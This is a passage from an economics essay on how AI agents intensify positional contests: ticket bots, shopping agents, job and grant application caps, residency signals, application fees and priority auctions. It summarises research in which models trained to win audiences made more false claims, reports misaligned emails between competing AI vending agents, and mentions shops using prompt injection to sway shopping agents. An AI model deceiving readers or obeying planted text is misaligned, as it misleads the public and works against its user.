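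The ticket platforms are in a good position to enforce limits, but they have less reason to be strict because they charge fees on resold tickets as well as new ones. The FTC has sued Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, under the same law. Live Nation replies that the agency is punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers do (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*).

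Personal agents have made the law harder to apply. When only brokers had software, a ticket seller could block any buyer that looked automated. By late 2026, an automated buyer might be working for a fan who wants two seats. *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)* (Chambers, 2026), a half-serious blog post about ticketing, describes buying by agents as both a service to fans and a new opportunity for scalpers. Nobody seems to have measured how many fans buy this way, or whether they get more tickets than before.

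One response is to make agents identify themselves. According to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026), members of both parties in Congress introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in July 2026. It would require AI programs that visit websites in disguise to disclose their identity and purpose. That might let a venue admit fans' agents and refuse brokers', as long as brokers told the truth. But a broker willing to invent 75 customers might also lie about its agents.

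### When sellers change their prices

Shops can usually restock goods such as kettles, so shoppers' agents seldom compete over a fixed supply. An agent that compares prices and reads the small print should help its user and harm only the shops, unless they respond by changing the prices and fees that everyone pays, including people without an agent.

Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated a car rental market in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, with language models playing both the renters and six competing firms. The firms charged less per day than a rental cost them and made up the difference with two fees, one for returning the car without enough fuel and one for a pre-selected extra that renters had to cancel online by a deadline. Half the renters then received an AI assistant that could cancel the extra for them.

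In theory, renters without assistants should end up paying more. Suppose every renter pays a $10 fee on a one-day rental, and the firms use it to keep the daily rate low. If assistants help half the renters avoid the fee, firms lose an average of $5 a rental and raise the daily rate by $5 to make up the loss. Renters with assistants save $5, and the others pay $5 more.

The simulation turned out better than that. While the firms kept their prices fixed, renters with assistants spent $13.70 a day less. Once firms could respond, they raised the daily rate by $4.40, and the saving fell to $8.70. Renters without assistants paid 38 cents more on average, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The firms had also cut their fees, which helped everyone. Some of the saving was unrelated to fees, because about one in seven renters without an assistant never booked a car and had to take taxis.

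The result depended on how the firms behaved. In a version where firms defended high fees, renters without assistants paid $5.60 more a day. In another, where firms mostly followed a pricing program and charged low fees, these renters paid $4.70 less. Firms could also block the assistants by requiring a phone call to cancel. Assisted renters then cancelled in time in only 13 percent of cases, compared with 97 percent when they could cancel online.

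The simulated renters also read the terms on more than 80 percent of days, while studies of real shoppers have found that 1 percent or fewer open them. Real firms have many more inattentive customers to charge, so the cost to people without assistants could well be more than 38 cents.

Better information can also leave shoppers worse off by making sellers compete less on price. In *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) prove that lower search costs never make consumers worse off in the price-setting version of their model, but that more informative search can. A simpler example shows how. Two caterers can each do a job for $20, and a suitable meal is worth $100 to a customer. Each caterer suits half the customers, independently of whether the other does.

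If customers can't find out in advance which caterer suits them, both look the same, and a meal from either is worth $50 to them on average. Customers choose the cheaper one, so competition pushes the price down to $20, and each customer gains $30 on average.

Suppose agents now ask enough questions to learn which caterers suit each customer. A quarter of customers can use either caterer, a quarter only the first, a quarter only the second and a quarter neither. Each caterer could charge $100 and still sell to the quarter who can use only that caterer, earning an average of $20 per customer in the market. Neither will accept a lower profit, so prices stay high. The total gain doubles to $60 per customer because nobody buys an unsuitable meal, but the caterers take $40 of it, leaving customers with $20 instead of $30.

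Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, show that even an accurate recommendation can do harm when people make the final choice themselves. In their model, shoppers give too much weight to whichever differs more, proportionally, between two products: price or quality. Suppose a shopper compares a good kettle, worth $100 to her and priced at $60, with a poor one worth $40 and priced at $25. The difference in quality stands out, so she buys the good one and gains $40. Now suppose an AI assistant instead shows her the good kettle at $58 next to a middling one worth $88 and priced at $49. The assistant correctly ranks the good kettle first, but the difference in price stands out, so she buys the middling one and gains $39.

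An agent that chose the kettle itself would avoid this mistake. Guo and colleagues find that shoppers as a group can gain even when some lose, and that prices can rise with either kind of AI, depending on which products the shop sells.

*Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) compares two ways of helping an AI buyer deal with complicated prices from two sellers. A buyer with a calculator found the best offer 84 percent of the time, while one that saw a verified total price found it 69 percent of the time. But once the sellers could respond, consumers did better with the verified totals, even in the outcome that was worst for them. This ranking is fragile, because the estimated difference ranged from negative to positive when Ning varied the scenarios.

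These studies are all theories or simulations, so they show what sellers could do rather than what they have done. They all imply that testing a shopping agent at fixed prices measures only its effect before sellers adjust their prices.

### Competing for an audience

Sellers, politicians and people who post online also compete for attention, which is a positional good because nobody can read everything. They can use AI to win more of it. Most of the resulting burden may fall on the audience.

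El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when training rewards a language model for winning. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on three tasks: advertising a product, campaigning for a candidate and posting about a news story. A model wrote two messages about the same subject, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning message. In one version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments.

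The trained models won more often and made more false claims. In that version, Qwen's social media posts beat the untrained model's 57.5 percent of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Llama's advertisements won about 56 percent of the time, and the share that were misleading rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent. Harmful content increased in 18 of El and Zou's 20 comparisons, even though they had told the models to stick to the facts. Both exceptions involved Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8 percent to 5.5 or 6.6 percent, depending on the training method.

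Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and another language model simulated the readers. Real people also preferred the trained model's advertisements when El and Zou showed them both versions, choosing them 56 percent of the time. The models were weak even for 2025, so better ones might win without deceiving anyone, or might deceive people more skilfully.

Each win for the trained model is a loss for its rival. If both sides train their models in the same way, each should again win about half the time, and readers will see more false claims from both. The harm from this race falls on the readers, whereas the candidates in Frank's example pay for their own suits.

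Scarcity can have a similar effect without any special training. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li and Acquisti (2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending machine businesses for a simulated year. A classifier labelled 12.6 percent of them misaligned, meaning that the agent's behaviour departed from what people want from it. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.58 times higher when the sender was short of stock, and 1.65 times higher when it was replying to a misaligned email.

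Even honest content can become a burden if there is enough of it. Suppose a hotel has 20 reviews, ten of them useful. Someone who opens the reviews in random order finds a useful one after about two. If AI adds 80 plausible reviews that say nothing useful, she has to open about nine. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, include this effect in a model of a market for online content. When extra content bothers readers only a little, cheap AI writing makes people better off overall. When it bothers them a lot, people gain at first but lose as more content appears, although prices keep falling. Zhang and Zhang chose the strength of this effect themselves, so we can't tell from the model which case applies to the real internet.

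### Writing for AI readers

A reader's agent could open the 100 reviews for her, but that would solve the problem only until reviewers began tailoring their reviews to the agent. Guo and colleagues note that retailers already edit their websites to appear more often in AI recommendations. They also report that visits from AI tools to American shopping sites rose almost eightfold between the 2024 and 2025 holiday seasons, though from a small base.

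Some of this editing is useful. Adding a kettle's capacity and energy use to its description helps the agent and the person using it. But if ten shops hire consultants to make the same facts more appealing to a language model, still only one can come first, so the effort is close to pure waste, like the hidden text in job applications. Shops gain more from this kind of editing when wording easily sways the agent. Some agents in 2025 were easy to sway. Zhu and colleagues' buyers revealed their budgets to sellers who simply asked. An agent that chose by price, measurements and verified reviews would give shops less reason to polish their descriptions.

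Anthropic suggests that sellers could learn to compete for agents' attention, and that this might lead to prompt injection, planting text that makes an agent do something its user didn't ask for. A shop that used prompt injection to sell a kettle would take a sale from its rivals and leave the user with a kettle she didn't want.

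## Caps on applications and limited signals

A shopper's agent cannot limit how many reviews people post, but employers, funders and dating apps can set caps on how many applications or messages one person may send or one receiver may get.

A cap most obviously reduces the number of applications. In the earlier example of 200 job seekers and 40 firms, a cap of five applications per person would cut the average firm's pile from 200 back to 25.

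A cap on senders also makes applications more informative. Someone who can apply everywhere loses nothing by applying to a firm she hardly cares about. If she can send only five applications, applying to one firm uses up a chance to apply to another, so a firm that hears from her can infer that she prefers it to most of the others. This is a costly signal, like those in Spence's model, but she gives up a chance elsewhere instead of an evening's work. AI that writes her letter in a minute doesn't raise the cap, so she still has to choose where to apply. The firm learns mostly about her interest in the job, although people with few applications also have a reason to avoid jobs they don't expect to get.

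### A limit that employers could lift with one click

Applicants have little reason to consider how much one more application improves the hire. Suppose hiring an applicant is worth between $0 and $100 to an employer, with every value equally likely, and the employer picks the best applicant. The best of 50 applicants is worth $98.04 on average and the best of 51 is worth $98.08, so the 51st application adds about four cents. But the person who sends it has a one-in-51 chance of being picked, and if she values the job at $100, that chance is worth $1.96 to her. She will apply if applying costs less than that, and nearly all of her gain comes at the expense of the other 50.

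Horton and Vasserman tested a remedy on a large online labour market for remote work such as programming and data entry. Their experiment covered about 46,000 job posts over four months. For a random half of the posts, the site hid the job from new applicants once it had 50 active applications or had been up for five days. Horton and Vasserman call this a soft cap because an employer who wanted more applications could reopen the job by pressing a button.

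*Reducing congestion in labor markets* (Horton, Vasserman and Watt, 2024) reports that a cap on applications per job cut the number of applicants by 11 percent. The cap had no detectable effect on whether employers hired anyone, the quality of the match, wages, hours worked or feedback. Only about 7 percent of employers opted out of the cap. Employers hired fewer late applicants but made up for it by hiring more early ones.

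Only about 10 percent of jobs attracted at least 50 applicants, but those jobs received about 40 percent of all applications, so a cap of 50 could affect many job seekers.

An application to a capped job was about 17 percent more likely to succeed. Employers made the same number of hires, so applicants gained by wasting fewer applications rather than by getting more jobs. The 11 percent may overstate the effect of capping every job, because people who found a capped job closed could apply to an uncapped one instead, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

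Personal agents would expose a weakness in this design, which accepts the first 50 applicants. If thousands of agents watch for new jobs, the places could fill within seconds, and people would need faster agents to compete, just as traders needed faster cables. Closing every job after five days, however many people have applied, would remove the advantage of applying first but would not limit the number of applications.

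### Signals for hospital training posts

Markets can also leave applications unlimited but limit the signals of interest that applicants attach to them. In the United States, new doctors apply to residency programmes for training in a specialty. The programmes interview some applicants, both sides submit rankings, and a clearinghouse matches them. Many specialties now let each applicant mark a few applications with a free "signal" of special interest.

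The number of signals varies a lot by specialty. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which runs the application system, lists 5 signals for family medicine, 30 for orthopaedic surgery, and 3 "gold" and 25 "silver" ones for dermatology in *Program Signaling for the 2027 MyERAS® Application Season*.

Byrd, Dunleavy and Jurich (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Program Signaling*, give the average number of applications per applicant in four specialties.

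| Specialty and signals allowed in 2025 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic surgery (30) | 86 | 77 | 61 | 45 |
| Anaesthesiology (5 gold, 10 silver) | 60 | 65 | 59 | 47 |
| Emergency medicine (5) | 57 | 49 | 44 | 43 |
| Internal medicine (3 gold, 12 silver) | 69 | 72 | 75 | 70 |

Large signal allotments seem to reduce applications most. Ear, nose and throat surgery has tried both small and large ones. Hatley, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Changing Signaling Volume Impacts the Importance of Away Rotations*, found that its applicants sent 74 to 79 applications each when they had four to seven signals, slightly more than before signals existed, and 47 when they had 25. Only 28 percent of applicants answered the survey, but urology shows a similar decline. Nwogu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Society of Academic Urology*, reported that after urology raised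 its allotment from 5 to 30, applications per person fell from 67.5 in 2024 to 44.1 in 2026, while interview offers stayed at about 14. Allotment size can't fully explain these declines, though, because applications fell by a quarter in emergency medicine with only five signals and hardly changed in internal medicine with 15.

AAMC's *2026 Analysis* (2026) suggests why a large allotment of signals cuts applications. It compares how often applicants got an interview with and without a signal. The figures below are for the median programme.

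| Specialty | American MD graduates, signal | American MD graduates, no signal | Foreign graduates, signal | Foreign graduates, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic surgery (30 signals) | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Psychiatry (10 signals) | 58% | 10% | 14% | 1% |
| Family medicine (5 signals) | 78% | 49% | 12% | 4% |

An orthopaedic applicant who doesn't signal a programme shows that it isn't among her 30 favourites, so the programme can fill its interviews with people who did signal. In family medicine, where applicants have only five signals, not signalling a programme reveals little about an applicant's interest in it. Byrd and colleagues describe a large number of signals as a filter or application cap, and a small number as a boost to an applicant's chances.

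The American Orthopaedic Association's *Preference Signaling for Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* tells programmes not to require a signal before offering an interview, and the AAMC warns that a large allotment of signals is "tempting to use as a threshold". Still, 81 percent of urology programme directors who answered a 2025 survey used signals as a first screen.

Applicants probably signal programmes where they already stand a good chance, so signals don't cause all of the difference in interview rates. After Byrd and colleagues controlled for exam scores, home state and ties to the hospital, signals were still the strongest predictor of an interview. But signals were not assigned at random, so applicants' other advantages could still explain part of the association.

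### How many signals to allow

Economists have tried to work out the best number of signals in simple models. One such model has equal numbers of applicants and firms, one job per firm, and a single round of offers. Tastes are random, so no firm is more popular than another. Each applicant signals her favourite firms, and each firm makes an offer to one of the applicants who signalled it.

When each applicant sends one signal, 37 percent of firms receive none and make no offer. The other firms' offers all go to different people, so 63 percent of applicants get one. When each applicant sends a great many identical signals, nearly every firm makes an offer, but it picks at random among the people who signalled it. Some applicants get several offers and 37 percent get none, so 63 percent again get at least one. The share of applicants with an offer is highest when each sends three identical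 signals.

*Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (Dani, Harris and colleagues, 2026) proves that signals work better if applicants rank them, so that each firm can choose the applicant who ranked it highest. The paper's formulas give these shares of applicants with at least one offer.

| Signals per applicant | All signals identical | Signals ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | 63.2% |
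| 2 | 67.8% | 71.8% |
| 3 | 68.1% | 74.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 75.4% |

Gold and silver signals are a rough form of ranking. In this model, 64 percent of applicants would get an offer with 15 identical signals, compared with 70 percent with 3 gold and 12 silver signals, the allotment in internal medicine.

The best number of signals depends on a model's assumptions. If firms that receive no signals make an offer to a random applicant instead of making none, a single identical signal is best, at 74.5 percent. In another model that Dani and colleagues describe, the best number is between zero and four. None of these models gives a best number near 30, but they count matches and leave out the work of reading applications, which is the main reason for a large allotment. APCCMPD's *ERAS Signaling Recommendations* (2026), from the directors of lung and intensive care training programmes, weighs the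 strength of each signal against the number of applications. Too many signals weaken each one, but they can also act as a "soft cap" on applications.

Signals can even reduce the number of matches. Dani and colleagues cite a proof that this happens when nearly everyone agrees on which firms are best, everyone knows about this agreement, and a few people have unusual tastes.

The effect of limiting signals also depends on who sends them. *From signaling to interviews in random matching markets* (Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2025) studies markets where signals determine who interviews whom, and examines whether any applicant and firm will regret not having met. A modest number of signals prevents nearly all such regrets if the scarcer side of the market sends them. Signalling by applicants can fail when they greatly outnumber jobs, because a firm meets only the people who signalled to it,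 while someone it would have preferred signals to other firms and ends up without a job. Applicants outnumber places in most positional contests, so giving each employer a limited number of invitations may work better there than giving each applicant a limited number of signals. This depends on how much interviews change people's minds, since the failure arises when first impressions matter more than what interviews reveal.

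### Dream jobs and roses

Job sites have started to copy the idea of limiting signals and applications. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025), a blog post quoting an article by Aki Ito of Business Insider, describes a Greenhouse feature called Dream Job, which lets people mark one job a month as the one they especially want. Employers were five times as likely to hire these applicants as others. LinkedIn says its paying members are 43 percent more likely to hear from a recruiter if they mark a job as their "Top Choice". It has also tested daily limits on Easy Apply, its quick application button.

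These comparisons exaggerate the features' effect, because people probably use their one Dream Job on a post that suits them, where they would have done better than average anyway.

Dating apps had such signals first, including the "rose" on Hinge and the "super like" on Tinder. In the best-known experiment, the economists Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle gave users of a dating site a few free virtual roses to attach to their proposals. Recipients accepted proposals with a rose more often, mainly when the sender was more sought after than they were, probably because people otherwise doubt that someone so popular is serious about them.

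Roses could help the woman in the earlier example, who received 60 AI-written messages a week. If each man writes to 20 women a week and has one rose, about three of her 60 messages will come with one. She can start with those, and the men's agents can't get more roses by writing more messages. But the apps also sell extra roses, so a rose may show that a man has money to spare rather than a strong interest in her.

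### Six grant applications a year

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project (NIH, 2025). It introduced the cap because it had evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. Under the same notice, NIH won't consider applications that AI has substantially written. If it detects AI after awarding a grant, it may start a misconduct inquiry or end the grant.

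The policy took effect on September 25, 2025. It covers new applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. Indiana University (2025) explains that an application counts only once it has passed an administrative check, and that it counts towards the year in which NIH's advisory council reviews it. Applications sent in late 2025 therefore counted towards the 2026 limit. An application with several principal investigators counts against each of them, but Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) notes that people can join any number of applications in other roles, such as co-investigator.

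NIH's cap of six applications a year would have affected few researchers in 2024, when only 1.3 percent of applicants submitted more than six, according to *Apply Responsibly*. Suppose that 13 of every 1,000 applicants used to send ten each and the others averaged 1.5. The cap would remove 52 of about 1,610 applications, or 3 percent. It does stop one person from sending 40, but if AI led all 1,000 to send six, NIH would receive 6,000 applications without anyone breaking the rule. A limit that hardly anyone reaches also doesn't show which projects researchers care about most, because they don't have to choose.

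Critics worried about the few researchers who do reach the limit. Minding the Campus' *NIH's New Rules Try to Curb Tech Abuses* (2025), an opinion piece that makes fun of these worries, quotes a report in *Science* saying that sending many applications is a "survival strategy" and that the limit will "squash collaborations like bugs". If each application has a 10 percent chance, a researcher who sends ten has a 65 percent chance of at least one grant, while one who sends six has a 47 percent chance. That is a serious loss for someone whose laboratory depends on the money, but with a fixed budget, other researchers win the grants instead. The objection about collaborations is harder to dismiss, because a project led by two researchers uses up one of the six applications each of them is allowed, while a project led by one researcher uses up only one in total.

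There don't seem to be any public figures yet on how the cap has changed the number or quality of applications. The first full year under the rule was 2026.

NIH has since considered limiting each researcher to a maximum of between two and four grants at once, according to Rock-Torcivia's *The NIH is proposing a grant cap* (2026). Such a limit would affect incentives more directly, since someone who already holds the maximum would gain nothing by applying for another. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) shows that commenters disagreed about whether counting grants is the right way to spread money more widely.

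### One person with many accounts

NIH can enforce a per-person limit fairly easily because it counts applications through researchers' accounts on its own system, as UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* explains. Even so, a senior scientist with ten ideas can ask colleagues to lead four of the projects. UC Davis' *NIH Update* advises researchers who may reach the limit to consider carefully whom to list as principal investigator. Asking colleagues to lead projects is legal and may benefit junior researchers, but it doesn't reduce the total number of applications.

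On most job sites, an agent could use new email addresses to open eight accounts in a few minutes and send 40 applications, even if each account were capped at five. Ticket brokers can open accounts under invented names because a ticket bought under any name can be resold, but job applicants have to use their own names to be hired. A site could therefore look for accounts that share a name and work history, and ask for proof of identity only when an employer is about to make an offer. This wouldn't catch somebody who applies through eight different sites, unless the sites shared their records.

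Checking everyone's passport or face at the start would be stricter, but the site would then hold a record of who had applied where, which a current employer might want to see and a hacker could steal. The check would also shut out people without the right documents, and others by mistake. If it wrongly rejected 1 percent of a million job seekers, 10,000 people would be unable to apply.

Proof of personhood is meant to protect privacy better. An organisation checks once that someone is a real person who hasn't registered before, and gives her a digital credential. When she uses it on a job site, the site receives a code that stays the same there but differs on every other site. The site can count her applications without learning her name, and two sites can't use their codes to match their records of her.

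But a friend who isn't looking for work could lend her his credential, so her agent could use his five applications as well as her own. The site could prevent this by linking each credential to the name on the application, but it would then know who she is.

### More work on fewer applications

A cap on the number of applications doesn't limit how much work goes into each one. Someone who used to spend ten hours on 40 applications can spend the same ten hours on five, giving each two hours instead of 15 minutes. An agent can do the same with its computing time. Some of this work is useful, but if the extra time goes into polishing, the cap saves employers reading time but doesn't save applicants any work.

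Medical students kept up other expensive efforts after signals were introduced. Many spend several weeks working at a hospital where they hope to train, which costs an average of about $1,500 in ear, nose and throat surgery. Hatley and colleagues found that applicants averaged 2.5 of these visits in 2023, when they had seven signals, and 2.7 in 2024, when they had 25. A visit still improved the odds of getting a place at that hospital more than anything else, including a signal. Signals did reduce that advantage, but applicants hadn't cut back on visits one year later.

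### Who loses from a cap

Caps are hardest on people who don't know where they stand a chance. Suppose ten firms are hiring, and an applicant has a 40 percent chance at each of five and a 5 percent chance at each of the others. If she can apply to all ten, she has a 94 percent chance of at least one offer. With a cap of five, she still has a 92 percent chance if she knows which firms to choose, but only about 74 percent if she picks at random. A cap would reduce the number of rivals at each firm, which would raise both chances under the cap, but an applicant who knows where to apply would still have an advantage.

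Good advice is worth more under a cap, because students have to guess which schools are likely to admit them. Deferred acceptance removes that guessing from school admissions when students can list as many schools as they like. Students at well-connected schools already get good advice from their teachers, while others may have to pay for an agent that guesses well.

Job sites could make competition fairer by showing everyone how many people have already applied for each vacancy. *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search* (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021) reports three experiments on a large job platform in which some people saw this information. Those people applied more often to vacancies with few applicants, but they also sent more applications overall. The information alone therefore wouldn't reduce the volume of applications, but a cap could stop the increase while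 people continued to spread out across vacancies.

Knowing their chances wouldn't help applicants whose chances are low everywhere. They depend on sending many applications, and a signal may help them little. In internal medicine, the median programme interviewed 24 percent of foreign graduates who sent it a gold signal, 9 percent of those who sent a silver one and 1 percent of those who applied without a signal. At those rates, 15 signals would bring a foreign graduate about two interviews, compared with about eight for an American MD graduate.

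Caps can also hurt people who don't yet know what they want. Ashlagi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stable Matching with Interviews* that earlier theoretical work showing the benefits of limiting applications assumed that applicants already knew their preferences. Someone who would learn only at the interview that she likes a job may never find out if a cap makes her choose five firms in advance.

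## Application fees, auctions for priority and taxes

A fee lets people send as many applications as they are willing to pay for, so a well-chosen fee can stop the applications that do more harm than good and let the rest through. A cap of five applications, by contrast, blocks the sixth even if the applicant is well suited to the job.

Suppose an application gives its sender a 5 percent chance of a job worth $100 to her, so it is worth $5. Her rivals lose $4 of that because their chances fall. The other $1 is a real gain, since she may want the job more than the people she might displace. The employer spends $2 worth of time reading the application. People are $1 worse off overall, but she sends it anyway because the $6 in losses falls on others. A corrective fee is set to match the harm an action does to others, so here it would be $6, and she wouldn't apply. If the application were worth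 $9 to her and did the same harm, she would pay the fee, and people would be $3 better off overall.

An employer could stop the same applications by replacing a $6 fee with a long form that takes $6 worth of time to fill in, but the applicants' time would be wasted, whereas someone would receive the fee.

| An application worth $9 to its sender | No hurdle | $6 fee | $6 worth of form-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
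| Sender's gain | $9 | $3 | $3 |
| Rivals' loss | −$4 | −$4 | −$4 |
| Employer's reading time | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |
| Fee received | $0 | $6 | $0 |
| Everyone together | $3 | $3 | −$3 |

The $6 fee is a transfer, so the total stays at $3 as long as whoever receives the money uses it well. The form turns a worthwhile application into a loss, and it stops deterring applications once agents can fill it in for a few cents. The fee still costs $6 whether a person or an agent writes the application.

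In practice nobody knows exactly how much harm each application does. An employer might hire the best of several applicants, each equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 to the firm. If reading an application costs 50 cents, the 13th is worth reading, because it improves the hire by 55 cents on average, but the 14th isn't, because it adds only 48 cents. If applying is free, hundreds may apply. If the job is worth $100 to each applicant, a $7.50 fee limits the number to 13, because each then has a chance worth $7.69, and a 14th applicant would reduce it to $7.14.

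Those 13 people pay $97.50 in fees in total for a job worth $100 to the winner. Little is wasted, but applicants as a group keep only $2.50. This is why Arnosti and colleagues found that fees leave applicants worse off unless they get the money back. Refunding each person's own fee would remove the deterrent, so a job site would have to share the money among all its members, whether or not they applied. An employer who kept the fees would earn almost $100 per advertisement and might start advertising jobs that don't exist.

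### When a platform starts charging

Huang, Burtch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion*, studied a large online labour market that introduced a charge for applications. Workers sent fewer applications, so employers had less to read. Workers also chose jobs that suited them better and put more effort into standing out, for example by messaging employers directly. Huang and colleagues conclude that matching improved. Because this was a quasi-experiment, in which the charge wasn't randomised, something else that happened around the same time could explain part of the result.

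Workers also became more likely to apply for jobs that needed familiar skills, and less likely to apply to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. This caution could hold people back, because taking a slightly unfamiliar job is a common way to learn. If direct messages stay free and agents write them, the flood could also move from applications to messages.

The time an application takes is often worth more than the fee. *Subsidizing Job Search Considered Harmful* (Filippas, Fradkin and Horton, 2023) studies a platform that charges one to six "coins" per application, at 15 cents a coin. Newcomers with the usual free allowance spent about 50 cents' worth of coins on each application. Each application also took about 7.6 minutes, which is worth $1.90 at the typical worker's asking rate of $15 an hour.

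If an agent does that work, the cost of applying falls from about $2.40 to 50 cents with no change in the platform's price. To discourage as many applications as before, the platform would have to charge about 16 coins on average instead of three or four. Applicants would be no better off, but the platform would receive the $1.90 per application that they used to lose in time, and it could give the money back.

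### Paying for the top of the list

Platforms can also sell a better position. *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from autumn 2021 in which workers on an online labour market could bid coins to "boost" an application into one of the top three places on the employer's list. All three winners paid the lowest winning bid. Workers who were outbid got their coins back unless the employer had already responded to them.

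The platform randomly assigned 106,788 employers to different versions of the list. Some saw boosted applications at the top with a label saying "Highly Interested". Others saw them at the top without the label, and a third group saw the ordinary list, on which boosting had no effect. A fourth group saw the boosts but not the platform's own "Best Match" label, and removing that label made no detectable difference. Workers didn't know which version an employer had.

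Even on the ordinary list, boosted applications were twice as likely to lead to a hire as others, so people were boosting applications that already had a better chance. The boost itself raised the chance of a hire by 41 percent, from roughly 30 to about 42 in every 1,000 boosted applications. About 80 percent of the increase came from the position on the list and the rest from the label.

Employers didn't hire more people, so the 12 extra successes came at the expense of other applicants. Employers also didn't spend more or give their hires better ratings. So for the applicants, this was mostly a new positional contest.

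Boosting an application still gives employers some useful information, because the people who paid were better than average. Boosting made an interview more likely but had no detectable effect on who got the job after an interview. Weak candidates therefore gain less from paying, which helps to explain the difference. Newcomers to the platform gained about as much as experienced workers in relative terms, so boosting could help people who have no ratings yet. Filippas and colleagues suggest that employers may also have saved time on screening, but their data don't show this.

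The contest is also quite cheap. If a job is worth $100 to a worker, an extra 1.2 percentage points in the chance of getting it is worth $1.20, so nobody should bid more than eight coins. The platform receives whatever the winners pay, and the only waste is the time people spend deciding what to bid.

Only 23 percent of workers boosted anything during the experiment, but an agent could bid on every application. The label would then be a weaker signal of the applicant's interest. The people willing to pay most would still win, but at higher prices the platform would take more of what they gained.

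The payment rule also leaves room for strategic bidding. All three winners pay the third-highest bid, so the worker in third place saves money by bidding just above the fourth. The bidding page showed the current top bids, and an agent could watch it all week. Charging the highest losing bid, as in the ticket auction, would remove most of the advantage of watching. A platform that sells the top places also has a reason to make the rest of the list less useful.

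### Frank's tax on spending

Fees and auctions need somebody who can charge for each application. Frank proposes a much broader measure, a steep tax on everything people spend. *Why Taxing Consumption* (Landes, 2015) explains how it would work. Each person's taxable spending is income minus savings, and the tax rate rises with spending. Someone who earns $300,000 and saves $60,000 pays tax on $240,000. Unlike a tax on luxuries, this tax doesn't require the government to decide which goods are positional.

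When the richest people build bigger houses, those just below them start to think of a bigger house as normal, and so on down the income scale. Frank calls this an expenditure cascade. He points out that the median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that traditional theories predict. He expects that if the rich spent less, everybody else would feel less pressure to spend.

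A 2007 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, disputes most of this. It argues that houses got bigger because mortgage rates fell, from 12.7 percent in 1980 to 7 percent in 2001. (Inflation was much higher in 1980, though, so the real cost of borrowing fell by less than this.) It also argues that Frank is inconsistent, because he describes positional goods as fixed in supply but includes houses and cars, which companies can make more of. It adds that people often want what others have because they have seen how useful it is.

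Frank claimed that the tax wouldn't really make rich families worse off, because they would all cut back together. The Cato article proposes testing this with a referendum of high earners only, and predicts that they would overwhelmingly reject the tax. Such a vote wouldn't settle much, since people who agreed with Frank about rank might still distrust the government with their money. But the objection has some force, because Frank's claim holds only if a bigger house is worth almost nothing apart from the rank it brings.

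The dispute over jobs is more relevant to AI agents. Frank compares people competing for top posts to prospectors on a crowded gold field, where a newcomer mostly finds gold that others would have found. The Cato article replies that nobody owns a gold field, whereas the firms that hire hedge fund managers own their money and won't waste it. Frank himself says that a slightly better chief executive can add hundreds of millions of dollars to a large company's profits. But a firm's willingness to pay for the best candidate doesn't show that the right number of people are competing, because the firm doesn't compensate the losers for the years they spent trying.

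Andrew Kashdan and Daniel Klein criticised Frank in "Assume the Positional" (2006). Frank thanked them in *Taking Libertarian Concerns Seriously* for reading him carefully, then responded to their complaint that he lacked "libertarian sensibilities about politics, government, and society". He also answered criticism from the economist David Friedman, who posted the answer on his blog as *Robert Frank's Reply*.

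There Frank argues that rank has practical value whether or not anyone is envious, again citing parents who compete for houses near good schools. He had already written that taxing positional spending doesn't endorse envy, just as charging factories for their waste doesn't endorse pollution. He also thinks private firms already tax rank. Their most productive workers accept less pay than their work is worth and the least productive get more, which Frank interprets as compensation for being outranked. Because people can choose a firm far more easily than they can found a new society, he wants the government to do something similar.

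Frank adds that people compare themselves mainly with others like them. Friedman answers in *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply* that this defeats the argument for redistribution, because a suburban family gains no status from a poor inner-city family and so owes it nothing on those grounds. In *Following Arguments Where They Lead*, Friedman argues that if schooling is largely positional, as Frank says, society spends far too much on it.

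Friedman's point about local comparisons is a strong argument against a national tax, but it doesn't weaken the case for an application fee. People who apply for the same job are rivals whether or not they compare themselves with each other, and only they pay the fee.

Landes asks why Frank would tax spending instead of income or wealth, since a high enough tax on either could cut showy consumption even more. The usual answer is that a tax on spending doesn't discourage saving. Landes suspects that a moral dislike of consumerism is another reason.

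One advantage of Frank's tax over fees is that it would affect contests that no website controls. If the tax adds 25 percent to prices, a $100 prize buys only what $80 used to buy. In Tullock's raffle with four rivals, total effort would fall from $75 worth to $60 worth, whether people put in their own time or use software. But the tax would also make useful work less rewarding. Frank welcomed that in 1985, according to the Cato article, and later argued that it wasn't clear that taxes reduce work at all.

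### Taxing the computing

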